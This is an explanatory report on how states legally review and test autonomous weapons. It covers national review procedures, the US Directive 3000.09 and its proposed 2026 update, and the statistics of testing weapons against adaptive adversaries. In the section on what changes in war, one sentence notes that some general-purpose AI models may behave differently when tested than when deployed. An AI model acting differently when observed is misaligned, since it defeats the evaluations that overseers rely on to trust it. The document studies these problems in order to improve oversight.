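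None of the six descriptions mentions predictability or autonomy, or gives a maximum error rate. The procedures still apply to autonomous weapons, because they apply to new weapons generally. The United States is the only one of the nine states described as having a separate policy review for certain autonomous weapons. It has also used numerical limits for simpler weapons. A 2008 policy planned to restrict its forces, after 2018, to cluster munitions that leave no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The legal reviewer did not choose that limit, which came from the policy itself.

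More recent rules on military AI have mostly developed alongside legal review. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) describes a British directive of November 2024 that requires safe and responsible practices in all defence projects involving AI. Each military command has since named a senior officer for responsible AI. In November 2025 the Ministry of Defence also began a pilot of the AI Model Arena, a platform that tests models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The results could help the military lawyers, especially if the benchmarks resemble the conditions in which forces will use the weapon.

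### How many states review weapons

No one knows how many states review their weapons. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) put the number known to have national review processes at fewer than 30. A 2019 count in The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, cited by Buchan, put the number known to conduct reviews at fewer than 20. The counts may differ because a state can have a procedure on paper and seldom use it, so the lower figure does not mean that states stopped conducting reviews.

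Both figures leave out states that review weapons in secret, and they may include some that announced a procedure and then neglected it. The 2019 count also covers all states, not only parties to the Protocol. At most about one in ten parties is therefore known to do what Article 36 requires.

In the Asia-Pacific region, The Strategist found only Australia and New Zealand on record as reviewing weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen do not cover Australia, but it has since become one of the most active states in this field. It hosted expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and 2024, and convened a third in Geneva in 2025. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts from eight states attended the second meeting and that weapons review is still "far from universal".

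Ukraine shows why it is difficult to count the states that conduct weapons reviews. Products that receive funding or go on sale through Brave1, its state-led defence technology programme, reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how the review works. Anyone counting would have to decide whether a reported requirement is enough to include Ukraine.

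### Reviews and the speed of procurement

Brave1 also shows how much faster states now buy some weapons than they did when they designed these procedures. Ukrainian units can order directly from an online catalogue of over 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. Sweden's delegation was carrying out two or three reviews a year in 2017, and Norway's committee had to meet only twice a year. Neither could handle a catalogue of that size without many more staff or a way to sort products by risk. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026) describes an April 2026 meeting in Kyiv, where the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together to discuss how to review weapons that many different units and companies develop, buy and modify.

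States at peace are also trying to buy faster. In 2023 the United States began Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Goussac and Boulanin could not establish from public documents how officials would fit thorough legal, safety and ethical reviews into that time. The United Kingdom now aims to deliver digital programmes within three years and to field a basic version early, then improve it. If a lawyer reviews and approves the basic version, soldiers may be using something quite different two years later.

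Goussac and Boulanin argue that procurement can help reviewers as well as rush them. The contract can require the supplier to hand over documents for the legal review and cooperate with further assessments as the system changes. This is probably their most practical proposal, because a reviewer who first asks for training records or raw test results after the ministry has signed the contract may find that the supplier has no duty to provide them and regards them as trade secrets.

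They also want states to be able to test suppliers' claims independently, using their own staff or outside evaluators they trust. Independent testing matters because a supplier can give an assurance that no one has checked. Many of the procedures in the table allow for extra tests but do not guarantee them, and the Dutch make testing depend on available time and resources.

Their third proposal is that states publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. This would make some of the choices in a review public before any particular weapon is under review. It would also help smaller companies, which could design for a known standard. But a single error rate would not show how performance changes with conditions, as with Seeker B in fog, so the document would need to state the operating conditions for each figure.

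### States as judges of their own weapons

The campaign group Article 36 objects that national reviews leave decisions about autonomous weapons to the states that want them. A state that doesn't want them has nothing to review and no formal way to object when another state approves one, even though its people might be the targets. The group also argues that reviewers tend to focus on explicit legal bans and leave out wider humanitarian and ethical concerns.

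Supporters of national reviews reply that states have their own reasons to do them properly. The ICRC (2016) described reviews as in states' interests in its report on a meeting where British and Belgian officials discussed their procedures. A defence ministry has reason to avoid a weapon that kills its own troops or that it will have to withdraw. Its interest is weaker when the weapon's errors harm foreign civilians and are hard to trace back to the weapon.

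Some procedures already separate the reviewer from the buyer. Sweden's delegation is independent of the armed forces, but its decisions are not binding, and the authority that wants the weapon is responsible for the tests. New Zealand's reviewer works inside the defence force but can stop a weapon entering service. A strong review would need an independent reviewer with the power to stop a weapon entering service, and test data that did not come only from the buyer.

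### Secrecy and what states could publish

States have no duty to disclose their reviews. The records can contain classified performance data and companies' trade secrets, which is why the United States classifies its own. Belgium does not classify its records but restricts access to people who need to know. The public can request official documents in Sweden and New Zealand, although Sweden excludes classified ones.

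Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether reviews work. In 2016 the group Article 36 pointed to a lack of evidence that they had ever prevented a state from adopting a problematic weapon. This is a fair criticism of the public record, but it is weak evidence that reviews are ineffective. If other services behave like the Dutch ones, which can withdraw a request once they hear that it will fail, many refusals would leave no formal decision to publish. Nearly all Dutch approvals also carry conditions, so a count of refusals would miss much of what the reviewers do, though outsiders can't tell how strict those conditions are.

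The ICRC has recommended that states consider telling others when a weapon fails a review, but the organisation Article 36 found no evidence that any state had done so. A state might disclose that it rejected a weapon on general legal grounds without much risk. It has a much stronger reason to keep the conditions on an approved weapon secret, because an enemy who learned that a seeker must not be used in fog could choose to attack in fog.

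A ministry could avoid this problem by publishing only its procedure, its general test methods, and the number of weapons it approved, restricted and refused each year. This information would not normally reveal where a particular weapon fails, but it would let a parliament notice, for example, that the ministry had reviewed only two of the thirty autonomous systems it had bought.

### Differences in skill and legal standards

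The group Article 36 says that many review teams consist largely of lawyers, and it doubts that they can assess complex technical systems. Buchan would reply that a legal review needs lawyers, but that they must understand the weapon well enough and work closely with people who understand it better. For a weapon that uses AI, this means the lawyers must be able to follow how engineers trained it as well as read the test results.

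The Dutch and Belgian commissions bring together several professions. Both have a permanent seat for a medical officer, which reflects the older concern with wounds and unnecessary suffering. Specialists in software or statistics have no permanent seat, although both commissions can consult outside experts. For autonomous weapons, a statistician who can judge whether the trials support the claimed error rate may be as useful as the doctor.

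Cost also makes reviews differ between states. Boulanin notes that testing autonomous functions takes considerable money and technical skill, and suggests that states could share information, partly to reduce the expense. Belgium can already use other states' test results. Shared results work well for the effect of a bullet, which is much the same everywhere, but less well for a seeker that one state has tested in northern forests and another wants to use in a desert city.

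States may also reach different answers from the same evidence because they apply different law. Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom see value in considering human rights law, partly because soldiers on peacekeeping missions may do police work. The United States does not usually consider human rights law. As a result, one state could restrict a weapon that another approves without restrictions, even if both correctly understand what the weapon does.

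### Proposals for reform

Article 36 and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic looked for lessons in how the European Union and the United Kingdom regulate medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and less-lethal police weapons. Their initial findings supported reviews by people from several disciplines, careful study of health effects, and publication of some results or procedures. The findings also pointed to reviews in several phases, automatic re-review when new evidence of harm emerges, independent enforcement bodies, and clear political responsibility for the outcome.

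The comparison with medicines is helpful but limited, because a state reviews its own weapons. The state is the buyer, user and regulator, and sometimes the developer, whereas a drug company cannot overrule the regulator that judges its product. An independent national body could reduce this conflict of interest without making secrets public, since its members could have security clearance. States would find an international inspectorate far harder to accept, because it would need to know where their weapons fail.

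McClelland and the military lawyer W. Hays Parks both argue against a single model for all states. McClelland says a uniform system would make it harder for a state to fit legal review into its own way of buying weapons, and Parks considers having a review programme more important than its form. These arguments are persuasive about committees and paperwork, but less so about evidence. New Zealand does not need a commission as large as the Dutch one, but the two states could organise their reviews quite differently and still both require independent tests in the conditions where their forces will use the weapon.

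The meetings that Australia began are moving slowly towards shared standards of this kind. Governments described their national practices at the 2025 meeting in Geneva, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), and participants in the earlier Sydney meeting contributed to a separate text on elements of good practice. Taking part is voluntary, and Wolf and colleagues describe the participants as a community of like-minded states, so the meetings may have little effect on states that do not review weapons at all.

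The group Article 36 supports better reviews but does not think they can replace new international rules. It argues that without an agreed rule on human control, reviewers have no common basis for deciding how much autonomy is too much, and that sharing good practice will not give them one. The group is right that a committee of ministry officials should not settle that question alone, but officials would still have to apply a treaty. In 2016 the group cited "predictable, reliable and transparent technology" as one element of human control. If states made that a legal requirement, each national reviewer would have to decide whether a particular weapon met it.

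## The US directive on autonomous weapons

The United States already has a rule of this kind, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, although it does not use the word "predictable". The directive governs how the Pentagon develops, tests and approves weapons with autonomous functions. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it. The directive requires weapons to "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", which is close to what the ICRC means by predictability. It is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it, but it covers autonomy in much more detail than the six national procedures compared above.

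Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target. A loitering munition is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it against a particular formation of tanks, but autonomous if it searches a valley for any tank of a certain model, because choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a specific group. The testing rules apply in both cases. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

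The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. Officials do not always describe the directive accurately. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cites it for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz (2025), who led the directive's 2023 revision, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this requirement "doesn't even exist". A commander may therefore make the last human decision at launch. To make it well, the commander has to know what the weapon will do next, and that knowledge has to come from tests and training.

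### What the tests have to show

The directive requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software but does not define "rigorous". For verification, a developer could supply a list of written specifications with a test result for each. Validation would need trials in which soldiers use the weapon for the missions they expect to carry out. AI components have to be robust only "according to design requirements", so if the specification for a seeker covers only daylight, the seeker can pass without being tested at dusk.

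Testing must also be realistic, both during development and later, in operational tests. For the loitering munition, good evidence would come from flights over varied ground, in poor weather, with ordinary crews and with civilian vehicles in the search area. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans for major programmes. The directive does not set the number of trials or the range of settings, and deciding how many trials are enough is partly a statistical question.

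To show that a weapon functions "as anticipated", someone first has to write down what they anticipate. Testers could do this before each trial and compare their predictions with the results. An opposing team could then study the early trials and respond with decoys, jamming or new camouflage, since the directive specifies adversaries who adapt. Its definition of failure includes failures that such enemy action causes. American testers therefore have to consider deception, while the ICRC's "normal or expected use" standard leaves it unclear whether testers must. The directive limits this requirement to "realistic and practicable countermeasures" but does not specify who decides which ones qualify.

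The directive also does not specify whose expectations count. An engineer may expect the munition to attack 3% of the tractors it sees, while the commander who launches it expects it to attack none. If it attacks 3%, it functions as the engineer anticipated and so meets the requirement, read literally. The requirement protects civilians only if commanders share the expectation and the law allows it.

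The limits on time and area are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Testers can check this by letting the munition run out of time or by jamming its satellite navigation near the boundary. They should also cut its radio link, because a weapon that cannot reach its operator has to stop by itself. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a week-long search of a whole province could satisfy it. The ICRC wants strict limits on both time and area.

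The robustness requirement comes closest to calling for a number. Weapons must be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures", and the evidence would be failure rates for each set of conditions and an estimate of the harm from each kind of failure. The glossary defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This definition is sensible, since otherwise the safest weapon would be one that never fires, but it gives no figure for "acceptable" either. The 2023 text treats setting one as work still to be done, since the research priorities overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

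Before a weapon enters development, the directive requires its test plans to meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so a weapon that could sink a ship needs stronger evidence than one that could disable a truck. The officials who approve the weapon decide how much stronger that evidence must be.

After the first operational tests, further changes to the weapon need "appropriate" testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers must look for new operating states, such as a new search mode, and test any they find. If the weapon now moves between states differently, they may have to retest the whole system. These terms suit conventional software better than machine learning. If engineers retrained the munition to recognise a new tank, it might search, track and attack in the same order as before but also start attacking tractors.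 The directive also requires testers to identify "other relevant changes", which should cover this case, but it does not define "relevant".

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon's own news report on the revision, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), played it down: "The core of the directive remains unchanged." Breaking Defense also found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, although the text had grown from 15 pages to 24. Most of the changes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) are clarifications, but a few could affect what evidence a weapon needs.

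| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" the required behaviour | To provide "sufficient confidence" in it |
| Limits on engagements | Time | Time, area and other operational constraints |
| Software checks after a change | Regression test, which repeats earlier tests | "Best-available" means and methods |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and platforms, if they do not select people as targets | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels; equipment targets only |
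| Waiver in urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No exception stated for the legal review |

The first change makes the directive more realistic, because no test programme can ensure how a weapon will behave in war. It also makes compliance harder to dispute, because officials decide how much confidence is enough. The 2012 version had one precise rule that the 2023 version lacks. If an uncrewed platform carrying a semi-autonomous weapon lost communications, the weapon was not to start selecting its own targets. Designers can probably infer this from the 2023 definitions, but testers could check the 2012 rule directly.

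### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

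In most programmes, formal development starts after the preliminary design review, so a military service can build and test early prototypes without these signatures. Fielding means operational use. It includes prototypes that troops use in operations, but excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

At the first review, the officials must verify, among other things, that the design of the weapon's target selection accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the test plans are adequate. At the second review, they check the results. By then, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and a monitoring system must be in place to detect changes in the weapon's environment, data or use that could make it fail.

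Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or platforms against sudden or mass attacks, and engage only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

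A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision would be exempt. The loitering munition that searches a valley for tanks would need both approvals. It would need both again if the service later changed the munition's algorithms, targets or operating environment so much that it fell outside the original approval.

The exemptions depend heavily on intended use. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, yet they count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view. A service might therefore avoid the senior review by changing the manual without changing the missile. This is defensible if crews follow the procedures and tests show that the procedures work. But a missile fired at the wrong moment could still pick the wrong vehicle, and the three officials would never have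 examined that risk. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions, which suggests that the problem can be fixed without replacing them.

The 2023 revision set up a working group of policy, legal, technical, testing and military staff. The group can advise a service on whether a weapon needs the review, but the service has to ask for the advice. Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group gathers information for the senior officials and does not change the approval requirements. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to clarify who decides whether a weapon needs the review. This is a reasonable request because the service that wants the weapon may be the first to classify it.

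Approval also restricts how forces may use a weapon. Commanders must use it consistently with its "design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine", and its approval. This requirement partly makes up for American legal reviewers' limited power to impose conditions. It is less clear what a commander should do in untested conditions. If the trials never included fog, a cautious commander would not use the weapon in fog, but the directive does not explicitly require this.

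### The legal review and the waiver

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that a service intends to acquire or modify needs a separate legal review, even if it is exempt from the senior review. The senior officials consider policy and risk as well as law, so they can refuse a weapon that the lawyers have found lawful. They must see a preliminary legal review before they approve development and a completed one before they approve fielding.

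In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials involved in it. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The loss of that exception probably matters less than it seems, because the waiver covers only the senior approvals and their checklists, and the duties to test a weapon and review its legality are in other parts of the directive. A weapon fielded under a waiver should still have test results and a lawyer's opinion, but no senior official would have to check them before troops received it.

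According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver and to tell the defence committees within 30 days if the directive changes. The Pentagon must also report to those committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The approval criteria are public, but outsiders cannot see how strictly officials apply them. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report to Congress that found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the process had covered. Few weapons may have needed the review, since the exemptions cover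 so many systems, or the reviews may be secret.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must be consistent with both a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and an assurance policy that requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable and to undergo rigorous testing.

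The memorandum defines reliability in the usual engineering way. Its definition of robustness is more demanding than the directive's because it includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. None of the defined terms covers whether a commander can foresee what a weapon will do. Someone could monitor and correct a weapon that behaved unexpectedly if there was time to intervene, but there may be no time if an autonomous weapon is beyond radio range.

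Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) speculates that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems but keep a requirement for a human in the loop for lethal ones. The 2023 directive has no such requirement, so the update would have to add one. Relaxing the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems is more plausible, although some non-lethal weapons are already exempt from the senior review.

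The Pentagon did not publicly meet the deadline. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relayed a Washington Post report of 26 September that the new guidelines had not come out. The Post also reported that American diplomats had just helped to remove the words "predictable and reliable" from a UN draft, although the US directive contained similar provisions. No new version appears to have become public by early December either. The department may have finished one without publishing it, in which case the defence committees should have been told within 30 days. The 2023 text is the latest public version for now, so there are no new testing or review clauses to compare with it.

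### The case for faster approval

Supporters of faster approval point to Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions there on both sides. Most of these drones need a constant link to an operator and become useless when the enemy jams it, while a drone that can find its own target keeps working. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since a force that waits for perfect evidence may fight with weapons that no longer work.

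This is a good argument for gaining experience quickly but a weaker one for cutting the senior review. CSIS acknowledges that no country has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. CSIS recommends experimenting at American training grounds, which does not count as fielding under the directive. It also calls for thorough evaluation of AI systems and proposes extending the directive to software that selects targets and directs other weapons, which would bring more systems under review.

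Others blame slow procurement in general. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it as a response to an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. The command is due to begin initial operations by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A separate Hegseth memo aims to shorten the approval of weapons that shoot down drones, according to a November report, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). But supervised weapons that protect bases from drone attacks are already exempt from the senior review, so much of the delay in approving them must have causes other than that review.

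Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months. This supports the annual review that the memorandum ordered, but it does not show which requirements the Pentagon should drop. According to Horowitz, the 2023 text was worded broadly to make it adaptable.

### The case for keeping the checks

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, made a mainly military case for the existing checks. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host American forces. After such an incident, a host government might close its bases or airspace to the United States. An adversary could also try to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in haste.

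Gallego did not cite a case in which this had happened, and asked the Pentagon whether it had assessed the risk. The threat is still credible, because an enemy would gain more from reliably making an American weapon attack an ally than from making it miss. This is a strong reason to keep testing against adversaries who adapt, even if other parts of the process speed up.

Horowitz was less worried about the update and told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to put reliability first. As with weapons reviews, that trust is hardest to justify for errors that affect only foreign civilians, so a formal check is most useful for catching those errors.

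Nobody has published how long the senior review takes or how many weapons are waiting for it, so neither side can show how much delay it causes or what it has prevented. The Pentagon could set deadlines for the three officials, or have lawyers and testers work alongside engineers from the start, without losing any evidence. Small Wars Journal describes the memorandum as treating speed and safety as parallel processes instead of sequential ones. They can run in parallel during development, but the decision to field a weapon has to wait for the test results.

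People have to produce and check those results. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the operational test office by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). With so few staff, the office would have to take longer over each weapon or examine it less closely, even if the directive's wording stayed the same.

Congress could limit how far the Pentagon changes the rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the existing review process into law, along with testing criteria and the duty to show that weapons function "as anticipated". The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could give officials some of the data they need to set the thresholds that the 2023 directive left open. Liang links the wave of bills on military AI to unease about the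 administration's policies, including its dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The House committee's version of the defence bill leaves more to the Pentagon. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong safeguards in the bill.

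## What testing can and cannot show about a weapon's behaviour

The US directive requires tests that provide "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but does not set the number of trials, so reviewers have to judge how much confidence a given set of tests justifies. That judgment depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how closely the tests resemble war. Suppose a reviewer wants to know how often the loitering munition that searches an area for tanks will attack a tractor by mistake.

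### Kinds of evidence

The earliest evidence comes from analysing the design. Engineers list the ways each part could fail and trace what would follow. For some software they can also prove a property mathematically, for example that the munition never arms its warhead while its navigation system places it outside the permitted area. Such a proof covers every possible input, which no number of trials can do, but it establishes only the property the engineers specified. If an enemy feeds the munition a false satellite position, the software will work exactly as proved and the munition will attack in the wrong place. Engineers cannot write a similar proof for the software that recognises tanks, because nobody can specify mathematically what a tank looks like. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that machine-learning components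 may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts their outputs, so testers have to examine the complete system.

Simulation lets testers run the munition's software in an artificial landscape, often faster than real time, and in situations too rare or dangerous to stage. A team could test the seeker against a simulated tractor ten thousand times overnight, from every angle. But if real tractors carry mud and hay bales that the programmer left out, ten thousand runs without an error may mislead the team about how the seeker behaves on a farm.

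Laboratory and range trials use real hardware, so they can catch faults that nobody thought to simulate, such as engine vibration that blurs the camera. Their weakness is that engineers control the scene, often with a few clean vehicles parked in the open. Backstrom and Henderson's *New capabilities in warfare* (2013), an article on the law and engineering of weapons reviews, cites a 2008 report by Pentagon advisers on this problem. The advisers found that automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but was unreliable on real data, because developers had measured it with "unrealistic controlled data".

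In operational trials, ordinary soldiers use the munition on a realistic mission, ideally against an opposing force. These trials reveal mistakes that engineers would not make, such as launching towards the wrong valley. They are expensive, so there are few of them, and the results depend heavily on how well the crews have trained. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, cites an earlier review of operational tests that found poor crew preparation was one of the most frequent reasons for failure. Hawley also criticises testers for relying on questionnaires, since soldiers new to a system often "don't know what they don't know".

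Only records from use in combat involve real enemies and civilians. They are also the least complete kind of evidence, because a loitering munition destroys itself along with whatever it hits, and the unit that launched it may never learn that the supposed tank was a tractor. Commanders tend to use a weapon where they expect it to work, so the record overstates how well it would perform in harder conditions. By the time the record reveals a problem, someone has usually already been harmed.

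According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, no single method provides enough evidence, so testers should combine the results of several into one argument that the weapon is safe and effective. This works best when the methods miss different things. If neither the simulator nor the test range included tractors, agreement between their results provides very little evidence of how the weapon would respond to one.

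### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the munition examines *n* tractors in trials and attacks none of them. Let *p* be the true probability that it attacks a tractor it examines. The chance that it spares any one tractor is 1 − *p*, and if the trials are independent, the chance that it spares all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The reviewer wants to know how high *p* could be without making the clean record too much of a coincidence. By the usual convention, *p* is too high if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value of *p* for which

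(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Thus 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and supporting a claim of below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Giles, an engineer at the ordnance maker PacSci EMC, applies the same formula to explosive devices and calculates that showing 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence takes 2,995 successful firings.

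The 95% bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A munition with 300 clean trials may be almost perfect, but the trials cannot distinguish it from one that fails once in 150 uses. The 95% describes the method, meaning that if testers used it on many weapons, at most about one bound in twenty would be too low. It is not the probability that a given weapon's failure rate is below its bound, which also depends on how reliable such weapons usually are.

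If the munition attacks one tractor in 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

Repeated retraining and testing can also make a weapon look more reliable than it is. Suppose a developer retrains the munition's software twenty times, each version has a true failure rate of 1%, and each gets 300 new trials. Any one version has a 5% chance of completing its trials without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is over 60%. If the developer submits only that version, the reviewer will see 300 trials without a failure and nothing about the other nineteen versions. The number of earlier versions that failed therefore belongs in the test report.

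### Dividing the trials among conditions

Suppose the team runs 3,000 trials without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. The army expects to use the munition in five kinds of weather, on five kinds of terrain and against two types of tank, which makes 50 combinations. If the team divides its trials equally, each combination gets 60, and the upper bound for each is about 5%.

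Both bounds are correct, but the 0.1% applies only to a campaign in which the 50 combinations occur equally often. If the army fights the whole campaign in snowy forest under low cloud, against one type of tank, only the 60 trials held in those conditions are directly relevant. Suppose the munition attacks 3% of the tractors it examines in those conditions and none anywhere else. Its average failure rate across the 50 combinations is 0.06%, so the claim "below 0.1%" is true, but its failure rate throughout this campaign would be 3%. There was a 16% chance that the 60 relevant trials would show no failures.

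To support "below 0.1%" separately in all 50 combinations, the team would need 150,000 trials without a failure. Real conditions vary far more than that. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists factors such as sun angle, wind, vegetation, snow, wildlife, bystanders, radio traffic and enemy action, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. Testing each of a billion combinations just once, at one trial a minute, would take about 1,900 years. A simulator that ran a thousand trials a second would need less than two weeks for a billion combinations but more than thirty years for a trillion.

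Testers therefore have to choose which combinations of conditions to try. The guidebook recommends a statistical method called design of experiments, which varies several factors at once so that each trial provides as much information as possible. Ten factors with three settings each have 59,049 combinations, but 15 well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings at least once. Those trials will probably reveal a seeker failure that occurs whenever fog and dusk coincide, but may not reveal one that occurs only when fog, dusk and snow coincide. The guidebook also recommends sequential testing, in which the team uses early results to decide where to test next, and automated searches for the boundaries where performance starts to drop.

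These methods are good at finding failures, but the 3/*n* formula does not apply to their results. Testers who deliberately work at the edge of the munition's abilities will see more failures than soldiers would in normal use, so the failure rate they measure will be too high to use as a forecast. Randomly sampling typical conditions gives a better forecast but may miss dangerous edge cases. A reviewer needs results from both kinds of testing and should not add them together.

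The formula gives no information about conditions that the trials did not include. If all 3,000 trials took place in daylight, the results would be the same whether the munition attacked every tractor at night or none, and more daylight trials would not help. To extend the results to night, the team needs either night trials or an engineering reason to expect the same behaviour, for example that the seeker uses only radar, which does not depend on light.

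### What changes in war

The 3/*n* formula assumes that the trials are a fair sample of future use, but war seldom closely resembles a trial. According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told a 2018 meeting in Geneva that an autonomous system works only within its "design space", the context its makers had in mind, and soon becomes unpredictable outside it. Hagström considered it unrealistic to control for every such context, but still wanted extensive testing and competent operators. The formula also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, which is a safe assumption for a seeker but not for every general-purpose AI model.

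Trials must also be independent. Suppose the team gets its 300 trials by flying the munition ten times over 30 tractors. If the light on a given day largely determines how the seeker classifies every tractor, the 300 results contain little more information than ten, and the bound is closer to 26% than to 1%. Testers can reduce this problem by spreading the trials over more days and places, which costs more than adding tractors to a field.

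Independence matters in use as well, because every copy of the munition runs the same software. If 100 munitions each have a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in ten million. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. The average is one failure per hundred in both cases. *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation* (Darby, 2011) found that the accepted limits for American nuclear weapons applied to individual weapons and assumed independent failures, and extended them to cases where one cause disables several weapons. A reviewer of an autonomous weapon has even more reason to account for shared causes, because copies of software are more alike than ageing metal parts.

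Finally, nobody on an ordinary test range is trying to make the weapon fail. An enemy will look for a scene that causes the seeker to misidentify a target, then reproduce it as often as possible. Suppose a certain pattern of paint on a barn roof makes the munition identify the barn as a tank, and the pattern occurs by chance once in 10,000 scenes. Random testing would probably miss it, and the measured failure rate would be low. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every barn near the front, and the munition may then fail nearly every time.

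The directive's requirement to test against adaptive adversaries addresses this, but no formula like 3/*n* applies to the results. If a team of specialists spends a month trying to deceive the munition and fails, the reviewer knows that this team could not do it in a month with the access it had. An enemy that captures an intact munition could work on it for a year. Probably the best the testers can do is give their specialists at least as much access as an enemy might get, including access to the software, and report how much effort each successful deception took.

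### How to check a simulator

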